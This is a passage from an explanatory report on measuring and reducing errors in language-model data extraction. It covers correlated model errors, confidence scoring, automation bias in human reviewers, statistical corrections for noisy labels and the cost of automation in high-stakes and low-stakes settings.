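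An error can also recur across repeated readings because of the document's file format. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Not as Sweet by Another Name*, gave four commercial systems the same content as plain text, Markdown, JSON and CSV files. The systems made decisions, such as answering a medical exam question or predicting whether a borrower would default. In the two datasets where the researchers tested remedies, the decision changed with the format in about 44% of cases. Taking a vote of three runs lowered that share by 7 percentage points, and converting every file to the format that had worked best lowered it by 44 points.

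The second result is partly true by construction, since a model that always receives the same format is less likely to change its answer. The effect on accuracy is better evidence. On a set of patient records, the system built on OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 70% of the time with CSV files and 99% after conversion to Markdown. The models are old and the tasks are not extraction, but the lesson probably applies to extraction too. Running a model five times on a table that OCR software has scrambled won't restore the table.

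Repeated runs are more useful for flagging doubtful values than for choosing between them. In Jensen and colleagues' study of exercise trials, two sessions with the same model agreed much less often when the paper didn't contain the requested information, so disagreement is a sign that the model may be guessing.

Asking the model to check its own answer is cheaper still, but the gains vary. Oami and colleagues found that self-checking raised ChatGPT-4o's share of error-free background items only from 81.6% to 85.0%, and the other two models gained less. Gemini 1.5 Pro's outcome data improved a lot, but the model had left out most of the values the first time.

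### A second model

Two different models should share fewer mistakes than two runs of the same model. The best-known evidence for this in extraction is the drop in fabrication from about 2.5% to 0.25% that Gong and colleagues cite. The figures come from *Collaborative large language models for automated data extraction in living systematic reviews*, by Khan and colleagues. They had GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both from 2024, extract 23 items from each of 22 reports on prostate cancer trials. They refined the prompts on five reports and tested them on the other 17, which had 391 items in total.

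| | Items | Accuracy | Answers fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo alone | 391 | 89% | 2.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 391 | 90% | 2.8% |
| Both models agree | 342 | 94% | 0.25% |
| Models disagree, GPT-4-turbo's answer | 49 | 41% | 27% |
| Models disagree, Claude 3 Opus's answer | 49 | 50% | 41% |

Most of the fabrications were among the 49 items on which the models disagreed. The 0.25% therefore applies only to the items that a firm would accept without review, and a person still has to review the rest.

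Agreement between the two models protected much less well against omissions. About 20 of the 342 agreed answers were wrong. Precision on the agreed answers was 100% and recall was 92%, so in nearly all of these errors both models had left out a value. If a person resolved every disagreement correctly, about 5% of all answers would still be wrong, roughly half the error rate of either model alone.

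Khan and colleagues also showed each model the other's answer and asked it to reconsider. The models then agreed on 25 of the 49 disputed items, but only 76% of those answers were correct. Accepting these answers halves the work for human reviewers but adds about six wrong values to the accepted data.

A similar test with newer models found many shared errors. Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues (2026), in *Automated data extraction for systematic reviews*, used GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to extract 384 fields from eight studies of knee surgery. GPT-5.2 got 25 fields wrong and Gemini got 21 wrong. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about one field, but both were wrong on 15. The models may have given different wrong answers on some of those 15, which a comparison would catch. They also gave the same incomplete answer on about 27 fields, or 8% of those on which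 they agreed.

Vivekanantha and colleagues emphasise that at least one of the two models was fully correct on 95% of fields, but the categories in their results add up to 339 of 384 fields, or 88%. Both figures overstate what the pair can deliver, because someone has to work out which model is right.

Much larger tests on multiple-choice questions show that models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard and 42% on the second. Choosing wrong answers at random would have produced 33% and 13%. Errors were more alike between models from the same company and between more accurate models, even when those came from different companies. A buyer who pairs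 the two best models may therefore catch fewer errors than expected.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found even more overlap. Models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Multiple-choice questions offer only a few wrong answers, so these rates don't transfer directly to extraction. A document can contain thousands of wrong values, but usually only a few are plausible. If the only dates on an invoice are the invoice date and the due date, two models that get the invoice date wrong will probably both return the due date.

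The second model can also act as a reviewer that looks for mistakes in the first model's output. When there are several reviewers, it helps to investigate anything that any of them flags. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on 100 errors planted in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30, but all the systems together found 93. The seven that they all missed were deletions of information. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which also accumulate when a firm pools the flags.

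Model reviewers seem to be generally poor at catching omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes the same problem in AI-written clinical notes, where the judges checked what the notes contained and overlooked what was missing. A reviewer can look up each returned value on the page, but to find an omission it has to read the whole document and determine what should have been extracted.

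Shared errors also distort the scores that one model gives another. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used as a judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too. The effect was stronger when the judge and the model it scored came from the same company.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score ranks outputs by how likely they are to be correct, so that people can check the most doubtful ones first. The simplest score is the probability the model assigned to the words it wrote. Many providers don't reveal these probabilities, which can also be misleading. In Althoubi's study, a high probability for the answer predicted that the smaller Qwen3 model was right with reasoning off but wrong with reasoning on. Althoubi also used confidence scores to weight votes in 280 combinations of method, dataset and model, and none reliably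 beat a simple majority vote.

Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, is designed for extraction and doesn't need the probabilities. It works as follows:

1. A verifier model receives the original prompt, the document, the schema and the extracted record. It can be a different model from the one that did the extraction.
2. Software makes five separate calls to the verifier at the same time, with different instructions. Some ask for a score for the whole record, and one of these first asks for an argument that the record is wrong. Others ask for a score for each field. Others ask for a list of doubtful fields and then a score for the record. Listed fields get 0.1 and the rest get 0.9.
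3. Each field's final score is the average of its scores from the different calls.
4. The record's final score is the average of its whole-record scores. These include the harmonic mean of the field scores, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score.

The harmonic mean of a record's field scores is low if any field has a very low score. On the invoice with the date of 31 February, the four fields scored 0.99, 0.03, 0.16 and 0.98, which gives an ordinary average of 0.54 and a harmonic mean of 0.10. The effect is weaker in records with more fields. If one field scores 0.05 and all the others score 0.95, the harmonic mean is 0.17 with four fields but 0.72 with 56, so a single bad field in a long record can go unnoticed unless someone also checks the field scores.

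CONSTRUCT had the highest AUROC for finding faulty records on all four of Goh and Mueller's datasets and for all five models they tested. It beat a single request for a confidence score and, where available, token probabilities. It also ranked individual fields better than a method that makes a separate call for every field. Removing any one of the five calls lowered the AUROC by 3% to 6%, while adding more calls improved it by less than 1%.

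These results come from Cleanlab, which sells such tools and also built the test, although it has published the data and code. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank outputs, so a firm still has to work out where to set the cut-off and how many errors will score above it. The invoice example is also weak evidence for the value of a model-based check, because simple rules would catch both errors. A rule could reject 31 February because it isn't a date, and 1530.50 because it doesn't appear in the text. A wrong value that appears on the page in another role, like the date on invoice 1042, is harder to catch.

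Goh and Mueller write that scoring lets teams handle 1% to 5% of cases by hand while the model reliably does the rest. This is impossible on their own personal-data messages, where 54% to 74% of the extracted records contain an error, depending on the model. If people reviewed 5 of every 100 records from GPT-5, the most accurate model on this task, and all five were faulty, correcting them would still leave errors in 49 of the other 95. Even with the best combination of model and dataset in the benchmark, 23% of records contain an error.

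The claim is more reasonable if a "case" is a single field. GPT-5 gets 2.1% of the personal-data fields wrong, so people could correct every error by checking 5% of fields, provided the scores put all the errors in that 5%. They would still have to open more than half of the messages. Checking 5% of fields couldn't catch every error in the financial texts, where GPT-5 gets 5.1% of fields wrong.

A firm can catch every error by reviewing at most 5% of its records only if at least 95% of them are already correct. With 20 fields per record and independent errors, that requires a field accuracy of about 99.7%. Some of Cleanlab's clients may have documents that easy. A firm can check whether its own documents are by measuring document accuracy before deciding how many reviewers to hire.

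### Human review

People who check a model's work tend to trust it too much, which is known as automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

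| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Other studies had similar results. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice made people less accurate than they were with no advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial that found automation bias in doctors who used a language model.

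Rating a mammogram takes judgement, whereas a clerk can compare a date with the page in seconds. This should make reviewers of extracted data less likely to defer to the model, because people defer to a system more when its output is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Showing the passage each value came from would make checking easier, but reviewers would notice that the model had used the wrong passage only if they also looked at the rest of the page.

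There is also evidence that people don't always accept a model's output. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a real-world trial of a chatbot that prepared patients' information for specialists. A classifier could not tell the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who hadn't, so the doctors were evidently not just copying its text. However, that comparison doesn't show how many of the chatbot's errors they would have noticed.

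The second problem with human review is that people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare, so the problem gets worse as models improve and errors become rarer. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reports that misses in laboratory studies rise from about 10% to 30% or 40% when researchers change only how often the target appears. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% made misses four times as common.

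The main cause is a change in how people decide. Caruso and colleagues explain that searchers can still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, but they want more evidence before they report a target. Some also stop looking sooner.

Experts also miss more when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in one session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal work. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports miss rates as high as 30% in such work.

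A reviewer checking extracted records of which 1% are wrong is also looking for something rare. The size of the effect may differ, because comparing values with a page differs from searching an image. It would still be unwise to assume that reviewers catch nearly everything, especially late in the day after several hundred correct records.

Several obvious ways to help people find rare targets have had disappointing results. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven, including forcing people to slow down and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one increased the number found. That method mixed in short bursts of work with many targets and told people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting known cases among the real ones did no better than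 having two people read each mammogram.

Changing the order of work seems more promising. In the experiment in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022), people missed fewer targets when they searched an image themselves before seeing the computer's suggestions, and false alarms didn't increase. Data entry follows a similar principle. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, describes entering all data twice as far better than checking entries by eye, however skilled the clerk.

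In extraction, a reviewer should therefore read the value from the document before seeing the model's answer. Doing this for every field would take about as long as manual extraction, so a firm might do it only for the few fields where an error would be severe, such as the bank account and the amount.

### How many errors remain

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 records are wrong. A detector, which could be any of the automatic safeguards, flags 80% of the wrong records, and reviewers fix 90% of those. That corrects 720 records and leaves 280, for a residual error rate of 0.28%. Of the 280, 200 were never flagged and 80 got past the reviewers. In general:

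errors remaining = errors × (1 − share flagged × share of flagged errors fixed)

Better reviewers can do nothing about the 200, so the detector sets a limit on what the whole process can achieve. Measured detection rates vary widely. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 90 mistakes planted in AI research papers, and it found 60%. Using that figure and Litvak's, and still assuming that reviewers fix 90% of flagged errors, gives:

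| Detector | Errors flagged | Errors remaining, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| All of Litvak's systems together | 93% | 163 |
| Invented example | 80% | 280 |
| Litvak's best system | 71% | 361 |
| Checker in *To Err Is Human* | 60% | 460 |
| Litvak's worst system | 30% | 730 |

Research papers are harder to check than invoices, so a detector may do better on ordinary business documents. But some errors leave no trace in the documents. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates checks on US food benefits. The simulated AI flags 80% of the errors visible in an applicant's file, and staff correct 80% of the real errors they review. The AI never flags income from an undisclosed job, because nothing in the file mentions it. All these rates are assumptions, and nobody has yet measured them in a benefits office.

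If OCR software drops a page, a verifier that checks only the OCR text can't detect that values are missing. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 errors are of this kind and the verifier flags 80% of the other 800, or 640 errors. If reviewers correct 90% of those, they fix 576 and 424 remain.

The same sum can look very different for severe errors. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 errors are severe and the detector flags only 40% of them, because they are plausible values in the wrong place. The overall detection rate is still 80%:

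| | All errors | Severe errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any checks | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| Flagged | 800 | 20 | 780 |
| Fixed | 720 | 18 | 702 |
| Remaining | 280 | 32 | 248 |

The safeguards remove 72% of all errors but only 36% of the severe ones. If a severe error costs $10,000 and any other error costs $20, the expected loss falls by 37%, from $519,000 to about $325,000. Reporting only the drop in the number of errors would therefore make the safeguards look about twice as effective at reducing losses as they are.

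Severe errors can also be easier to detect than others. A simple range check would catch a payment of $1,000,000 from a firm that usually pays $1,000. The detection rate for severe errors therefore needs to be measured separately from the overall rate.

A second detector helps only to the extent that it catches errors the first one misses. If two detectors each flag 80% of errors independently, together they flag 96%, and 136 errors remain after review. If they miss exactly the same errors, 280 remain, the same as with one detector. Models often make the same mistakes, so the actual number will probably fall between these two. A model paired with a rule check, or with a person who hasn't seen the model's answer, should be less likely to miss the same errors than two models would be.

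If the detector also wrongly flags 5% of the 99,000 correct records, reviewers have to read 5,750 records, of which 14% are wrong. That is a much better proportion for human reviewers than 1%. But if they wrongly change 1% of the correct records they see, they add about 50 new errors.

### Why OpenSanctions reviews every record

A firm could skip the detector and have people read everything. If they miss 30% of errors, as radiologists can when cancers are rare, 300 of the 1,000 errors remain. The detector and its reviewers leave 280, and full review takes about 17 times as much reading. But full review leaves fewer severe errors. If people also miss 30% of the 50 severe errors, 15 remain, compared with 32 when the detector is used.

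OpenSanctions analysts check all data that a language model has extracted. Their screen shows the source next to the record, and they can edit the record before accepting it. They check everything, even though the output is usually entirely or mostly correct, because one missing or wrongly listed name can do harm.

The errors OpenSanctions describes also suggest that a detector might not be enough, since a missing alias leaves a blank that looks normal and a name without "jr" looks complete. Some datasets need a handful of corrections and others need hundreds, so an overall average would be a poor guide to how much checking a new source needs. OpenSanctions keeps the corrected records and plans to use them to test and improve the extraction, but it doesn't report how many errors its analysts miss.

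Whether full review is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a financial summary takes 27 minutes and a missed error wastes ten hours. Checking every line then saves time on average if the chance of an error is above 27/600, or 4.5%. If the checker finds only 70% of errors, the threshold rises to 6.4%.

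If checking a sanctions record takes five minutes and a wrong entry leads to 40 hours of investigation, reviewing every record saves time when more than 0.2% of records are wrong, assuming the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only 70% of errors, the threshold rises to 0.3%. Few of the systems tested so far have error rates that low. For a receipt, where a mistake takes ten minutes to fix, the same five-minute check would save time only if more than half of the records were wrong.

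## When a low average error rate is enough

When a mistake takes only a few minutes to fix, it can make sense to leave most records unchecked. Some people make the broader claim that a low average error rate is good enough for many uses. They argue that errors in large totals tend to cancel, that people make mistakes too, that many errors are easy to undo, and that refusing to automate has its own drawbacks. Each argument holds under certain conditions, but a firm can't tell from the average error rate whether it meets them.

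### Totals in which errors cancel

Suppose a firm adds up 10,000 receipts averaging €50, and the model gets 5% of the amounts wrong by €20 each. If it reads too high as often as too low, the 500 errors mostly cancel, and the total of €500,000 is typically off by about €450, or 0.09%. If it always reads too low, perhaps because it leaves out the tip, the same 5% error rate makes the total €10,000 too low, or 2%.

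When a firm counts the records in each category, errors cancel only if the model wrongly adds about as many records to a category as it misses. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 letters are complaints, and a classifier has 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It finds 950 of the complaints and wrongly flags 450 of the other 9,000 letters. It reports 1,400 complaints, or 14% of the letters, when the true share is 10%. Processing more letters doesn't help, because the number of false alarms grows in proportion to the number of letters.

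A firm that knows both rates can work backwards. If θ is the true share, *p* the reported share, Se the sensitivity and Sp the specificity, then:

*p* = Se × θ + (1 − Sp) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives a formula called the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to models that grade other models' answers. For the letters:

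θ = (*p* + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1) = (0.14 − 0.05) ÷ 0.90 = 0.10

The correction recovers the true share, but it doesn't show which 450 letters the model wrongly flagged. It is therefore useful for reporting the number of complaints but not for deciding which letters to answer.

Pinterest uses language models for this kind of counting, to estimate the daily share of views that go to rule-breaking content (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). A model labels a sample of posts at less than a tenth of the cost of human review. If the true share is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable views, about half of the violations it reports are false. Pinterest therefore applies the correction when the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the reported share.

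The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the firm estimated specificity from 100 letters that were not complaints, and the classifier wrongly flagged five of them. The 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. Even if sensitivity is exactly 95%, the corrected share of complaints could be from about 3% to 13%. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the corrected difference between two test conditions had an interval from −15 to +20 percentage points, too wide to show which was higher.

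Rare categories make this worse. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which looks for harm to pregnancies in police reports of car crashes, warns that when only about one report in a thousand is relevant, a corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. The study therefore applies the correction only within a preselected group of reports where relevant cases are far more common.

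The error rates must also be the same in the checked sample as in the rest of the data. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 checked pairs of reviewers' comments to correct GPT-5.4's judgements on 65,704 pairs and lists this assumption as a limitation.

### Correcting estimates with a hand-checked sample

Prediction-powered inference avoids estimating sensitivity and specificity separately. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start with the model's average over all records and subtract its average error in a small hand-checked sample. They call this average error the rectifier:

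estimate = average model label, all records − average of (model label − correct label), checked records

Suppose the classifier flags 14% of 100,000 letters as complaints. People check 1,000 of the letters, chosen at random, and find 99 complaints, while the classifier flagged 138 of the same 1,000. The rectifier is the difference between these two rates, 3.9 percentage points. Subtracting it from 14% gives an estimate of 10.1%.

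The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(*v*/*n* + *w*/*N*), where *v* is the variance of the model's errors, *n* the number of checked records, *w* the variance of the model's labels and *N* the number of all records. With the classifier's error rates, the margin is about 1.4 points, compared with 1.9 points from the 1,000 hand labels alone. Without the model, people would have to check about 1,800 letters to get the same precision.

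A poor model widens the interval but doesn't make it invalid, as long as the checked letters are a random sample of the letters in question. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the model's labels by a tuning number, so that a weak model counts for less. The best number in this example is about 0.67, which reduces the margin to 1.2 points.

Researchers often want to know more than a total, such as whether hate speech is more common among one group of posters than another. For such questions, Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023), in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*, propose design-based supervised learning:

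1. A language model labels every document.
2. Experts label a random sample, in which each document had a known chance π of selection.
3. A statistical model trained on the expert labels predicts the correct label for every document, using the language model's label and other known facts.
4. For each document in the sample, the researcher adds (expert label − predicted label) ÷ π to the prediction.
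5. The researcher runs the analysis on the corrected labels.

If experts check one document in ten, each mistake they find stands for about ten in the full set. A document with a predicted label of 1 and an expert label of 0 therefore gets a corrected label of 1 − 1/0.1 = −9. That value makes no sense for a single document, but the averages of the corrected labels are still accurate.

In a simulation by Egami and colleagues, uncorrected labels with 90% accuracy produced 95% confidence intervals that contained the true value only 40% of the time.

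### How labelling choices change research conclusions

Even random errors don't simply cancel when researchers compare groups. They make the groups look more alike. Errors that are more common in one group can do more damage. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a study of whether a new drug causes a side effect, with three imaginary labellers reading the patients' notes:

| Labeller's errors | Accuracy | Estimated effect (true effect: 1.0) |
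|---|---|---|
| Random | 85.0% | 0.62 |
| Misses 25% of side effects in patients on the new drug, 1% in the others | 93.6% | 0.37 |
| Misses 3% of side effects in patients on the new drug, 30% in the others | 93.8% | 1.43 |

The least accurate labeller came closest to the truth, though only slightly closer than the third.

Suppose a study compares the share of items with a given label in two groups of the same size. If 5% of all labels are wrong, the difference between the two shares can be off by at most 10 percentage points. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) warns that labels with 95% accuracy can bias an estimate by any amount, which is too strong for a simple comparison like this one. But many effects in social science are smaller than 10 points.

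Yang and Wang also reanalysed a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 pupils. Human graders' scores had given an effect of 0.44. When eight language models graded the essays instead, the effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35. All eight sets of scores showed that the programme worked, so a school that only needed to know whether it worked could have used any of the models, but a school weighing the benefit against the cost would have underestimated the benefit.

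In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured how often such errors change a study's conclusion. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models and several prompts. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the results with those from human labels. They use "LLM hacking" to mean a wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

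| Source of labels | Effect found where human labels show none | Real effect missed | Real effect reversed | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk is half the sum of the other three columns, which gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a real effect. High accuracy gave little protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt had an F1 of 93% and still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Deliberate manipulation was easy, because for 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a statistically significant effect.

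These figures probably overstate how often the research findings would be seriously wrong. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong if the result crosses the usual threshold for significance, *p* = 0.05, even if the estimate barely changes. The risk of a wrong conclusion approached 70% for results near that threshold. They also treated the human labels as free of error, and all the models are from 2025 or earlier. Still, some errors occurred even where the human labels showed a strong effect.

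Using 100 human labels without a model produced false effects about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 38% for uncorrected model labels. Corrections such as design-based supervised learning reduced false effects, but they raised the rate of missed real effects by up to 60 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, using those labels alone worked best on average. This is surprising because a well-tuned correction should in theory be at least as precise as the human labels alone. One possible reason is that a small sample is not enough to tune the correction well.

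Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers publish their prompts and analysis plan, then run the study on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tested 20 models on two questions with known answers. One question was what share of peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots, were written by AI. When a set-up produced a false effect on this question, the effect disappeared with the next model 74% of the time.

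The result for the other question, which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories, was 73%, but this is weaker evidence. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. Coin flips would reach that threshold 31% of the time, so a false effect would often disappear by chance. The study also suggests that firms that switch models should check a new sample before correcting any totals.

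### Comparing the model with what it replaces

A model can make mistakes and still be better than the clerk or software it replaces. In the medical reviews that Gartlehner and colleagues studied, AI-assisted extraction was at least as accurate as human-only extraction, and major errors were about equally common. *Cutting chart-review time and improving database accuracy in inflammatory bowel disease* found that AI-assisted review of patient records was faster than manual review and at least as accurate. AI-assisted review did better on details that are hard to find, such as a family history of cancer, probably because a person working alone may stop searching too soon.

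These comparisons are fair to both sides, but comparing only averages can miss a difference in severe errors. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2026) had two models write ward-round records for 256 poisoning patients. Three senior doctors graded these and the physicians' own records without knowing who had written them. The task involved medical judgement as well as copying.

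| | Physicians | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality score, out of 25 | 23.86 | 23.30 | 24.14 |
| Errors per record | 1.38 | 2.31 | 2.56 |
| Average harm score, from 0 to 7 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Records with potential for permanent harm or death | 2 (0.8%) | 5 (2.0%) | 8 (3.1%) |

DeepSeek had the best quality score but also the most errors and the most records with potential for permanent harm. Zhu and colleagues report a significant difference in the counts of high-harm records but not in the average harm scores, yet their published figures suggest the opposite. A standard test on the high-harm counts (2, 5 and 8) gives a *p*-value of about 0.16, while the averages differ by much more than chance would explain. A study needs about 1,500 records from each source to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 0.8% and 2.0%.

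*Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital administration, describes a pilot study of 356 AI-written notes. Doctors typically changed only 9% of a note's text, but 5.3% of cases had an error that could have caused serious or imminent harm if nobody had corrected it.

Even if a model and human staff make severe errors at the same rate, the risk may differ, because organisations have built their safeguards around human mistakes. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) gives the example of casinos, which rotate their dealers because people make more mistakes when they do one task for too long. Rotation does nothing about a model's systematic errors. If 50 clerks share the work equally and one misunderstands a supplier's layout, that clerk gets about 2% of the supplier's invoices wrong. A model that misunderstands the layout could get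 all of them wrong. A firm should therefore compare the model's largest cluster of errors with that of its staff, as well as their average error rates.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes decisions

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if "we care very little about any small number of decisions" in *Low stakes alignment*, an essay about training AI systems to act as people want. In such situations, only average performance over a long period matters, because people can notice bad behaviour and retrain the system before anything irreversible happens. In a high-stakes setting, a few decisions can cause a catastrophe before anyone can correct the system.

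In the formal version, *T* is the number of decisions, ρ is the largest loss a single decision can cause, and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from the results. The goal is for the total loss, compared with an ideal system, to grow no faster than ρ × *k* × √*T*, so that the average loss per decision shrinks as *T* grows. Christiano notes that this guarantee is meaningful only if ρ × *k*, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The proof covers systems simpler than language models. Christiano argues only that a similar result is likely for language models.

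Suppose a firm processes 2,000 invoices a week and corrects its system every week. If an error can cost at most $20, a week's errors can cost at most $40,000. If an error can cost $1,000,000, that limit rises to $2 billion, which is too high to be reassuring.

Processing one invoice can involve both kinds of decision: the archive tag is low-stakes and the bank account number is high-stakes.

An error is reversible in practice only if someone notices it in time. A supplier will complain about a late payment, which keeps *k* small. But if a classifier wrongly leaves someone off a list of people entitled to a benefit, that person may never find out, so the firm could repeat the mistake for years. A process can therefore be high-stakes even when each error is minor, if nobody is in a position to report the errors.

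Small errors can also add up. Christiano warns that a situation can deteriorate through thousands of small changes that people don't understand, even if no single decision matters much. In data processing, a 50-cent overcharge on each of ten million bills comes to $5 million. The average error rate wouldn't show whether the overcharges were spread across all customers or repeatedly affected the same ones.

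### The cost of not automating

Manual extraction is expensive, and the delay can cause harm. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Systematic Literature Reviews in Metabolic Phenotyping*, two people took about 32 hours to extract data that a model extracted in 3.5 hours. The human work would have cost about $520 at the minimum wage, compared with $4.50 for the model. The model's accuracy averaged 92%, but it was 58% for the time between a patient's infection and the study. A reviewer who needed that field would have to check it by hand.

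To decide whether automation is worthwhile, a firm can compare the saving per record with the expected loss per record. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, offer a framework for this in which every error has a price, the most that the user would pay to avoid it. They suggest about $1 for an online shop's search engine and more than $100 for medical notes. Since people make errors too, only the extra loss should count against the model. Automation pays if:

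*s* > Σ (*p*ᵢ − *h*ᵢ) × *c*ᵢ

Here *s* is the saving per record after paying for the model and any checks, *c*ᵢ is the cost of an error of type *i*, and *p*ᵢ and *h*ᵢ are the probabilities that the model and a person, respectively, make that error.

Suppose automation saves a firm $2.50 per invoice before errors are counted. The model makes a $20 error on 2% of invoices and clerks make one on 1%, so the model's extra errors cost an average of 20 cents per invoice. The firm still gains $2.30 per invoice, or $230,000 a year on 100,000 invoices, even though the model makes twice as many errors as the clerks.

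Now suppose the model may also occasionally make a wrong payment of $1,000,000 that a clerk would not:

| Chance of the wrong payment, per invoice | Extra loss per invoice | Net gain or loss per invoice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | $0.10 | $2.20 gain |
| 1 in 1 million | $1.00 | $1.30 gain |
| 1 in 435,000 | $2.30 | About zero |
| 1 in 100,000 | $10.00 | $7.70 loss |
| 1 in 10,000 | $100.00 | $97.70 loss |

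By the rule of three, the firm would need about 1.3 million invoices without a wrong payment to be 95% confident that the rate is below the break-even point. The firm may therefore not know whether to automate, even if it can calculate everything else in the comparison precisely.

The cost of an error can be as uncertain as its probability. Zellinger and Thomson estimate the cost of a wrong medical diagnosis by multiplying a malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that an error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500, which gives $333. This estimates what an error costs the doctor but leaves out the harm to the patient, including in the roughly 1,499 of every 1,500 errors that don't lead to a lawsuit.

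When prices are uncertain, they suggest repeating the calculation over a range of values, since the best choice is often the same throughout. If it isn't, they suggest averaging over the possible prices, but that average can depend almost entirely on a guess. For example, if an error has a 90% chance of costing $1,000 and a 10% chance of costing $100 million, its expected cost is about $10 million. Changing the 10% to 5% roughly halves the expected cost, and a firm seldom has evidence precise enough to tell the two apart.

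A more practical solution is to limit the largest possible cost. If a person reliably checks every payment above $10,000 before approving it, the worst automated error costs $10,000. The break-even rate then rises to about 1 in 4,300, which the firm could verify by testing about 13,000 invoices and finding no such error. The payment software has to enforce the limit, so that a misreading by the model can't change it.

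### Uses for which the average is enough

The table assumes that the average error rate is already low and comes from a fair test on the firm's own documents.

| Use | Is the average enough? | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging an archive for search | Yes | A wrong tag costs a minute and is easy to change |
| Sending letters to departments | Usually | Staff must notice misdirected letters and forward them in time |
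| Estimating total travel spending | Usually | Errors must be about as often too high as too low |
| Estimating the share of letters that are complaints | After correction | People must check a random sample of the same letters |
| Comparing two groups in a study | After correction | Error rates may differ between the groups |
| Extracting trial results for a medical review | No | Major errors must be no more common than with human extraction |
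| Paying invoices with a firm limit on each payment | No, but a feasible test can settle it | The test must show that errors near the limit are rare enough |
| Paying invoices without a limit | No | One wrong payment can outweigh years of savings |
| Screening customers against sanctions lists | No | One missed name can do serious harm, and nobody may notice it |
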